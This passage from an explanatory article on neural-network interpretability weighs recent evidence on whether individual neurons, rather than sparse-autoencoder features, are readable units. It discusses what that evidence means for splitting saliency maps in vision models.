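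Real residuals may matter less than this. The developer can easily measure their effect by running the rest of the network on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activation and comparing the two class scores.

### Neurons or learned directions?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. A standard example is the neuron Olah and colleagues described that responds to both cats and cars. If this explanation is wrong, a developer could split a saliency map by the network's own neurons, without a sparse autoencoder or the residual it leaves.

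Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early studies with Chris Olah, now argues that it was wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. What looked like random mixing was mostly neurons extending from one pattern to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

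The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from a different model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some had several unrelated ones. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether it would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.

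Two other studies support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

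That figure is not an estimate of how many neurons have one job, because a neuron can add the same concept each time and still fire on unrelated subjects. One neuron in the study adds "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which have nothing else in common. Someone naming the neuron would be puzzled by the texts that activate it but not by its output.

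Even when a model's computation is sparse, it can involve many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, always allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron were readable, there could be too many for anyone to read.

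The two camps may partly be describing different places in the network. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that overlapping storage occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream (unrelated to an autoencoder's residual) is the running total of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its output. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the chief technology officer of Goodfire, Cammarata's company, suggests small groups of directions as a third unit for that stream. In vision models, the group for "rabbit" has the ears in one place and the face in another. DRSA's subspaces, described in the previous section, follow a similar idea.

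When developers apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, the 768 numbers they treat as channels usually come from the residual stream, so evidence about neurons doesn't show that those channels are readable. The channels of a convolutional network are closer to the neurons in the dispute, and Cammarata has direct evidence about them. In InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, raised the share to 99 to 100 per cent. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

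That is encouraging for anyone about to train a convolutional classifier. It is less useful to a developer who already has the old GoogLeNet, since retraining the original design still gives messy late layers. The figures from language models come from text, so they don't establish how readable a vision transformer's neurons are.

A neuron that responds mainly to one feature can also be too broad to split a map usefully. The VGG-16 channel that responded to watermarks, a puma's whiskers and spider webs might count as a clean detector of thin pale lines. But a developer checking whether the network relies on watermarks needs to separate them from whiskers, and the label "thin pale lines" covers both.
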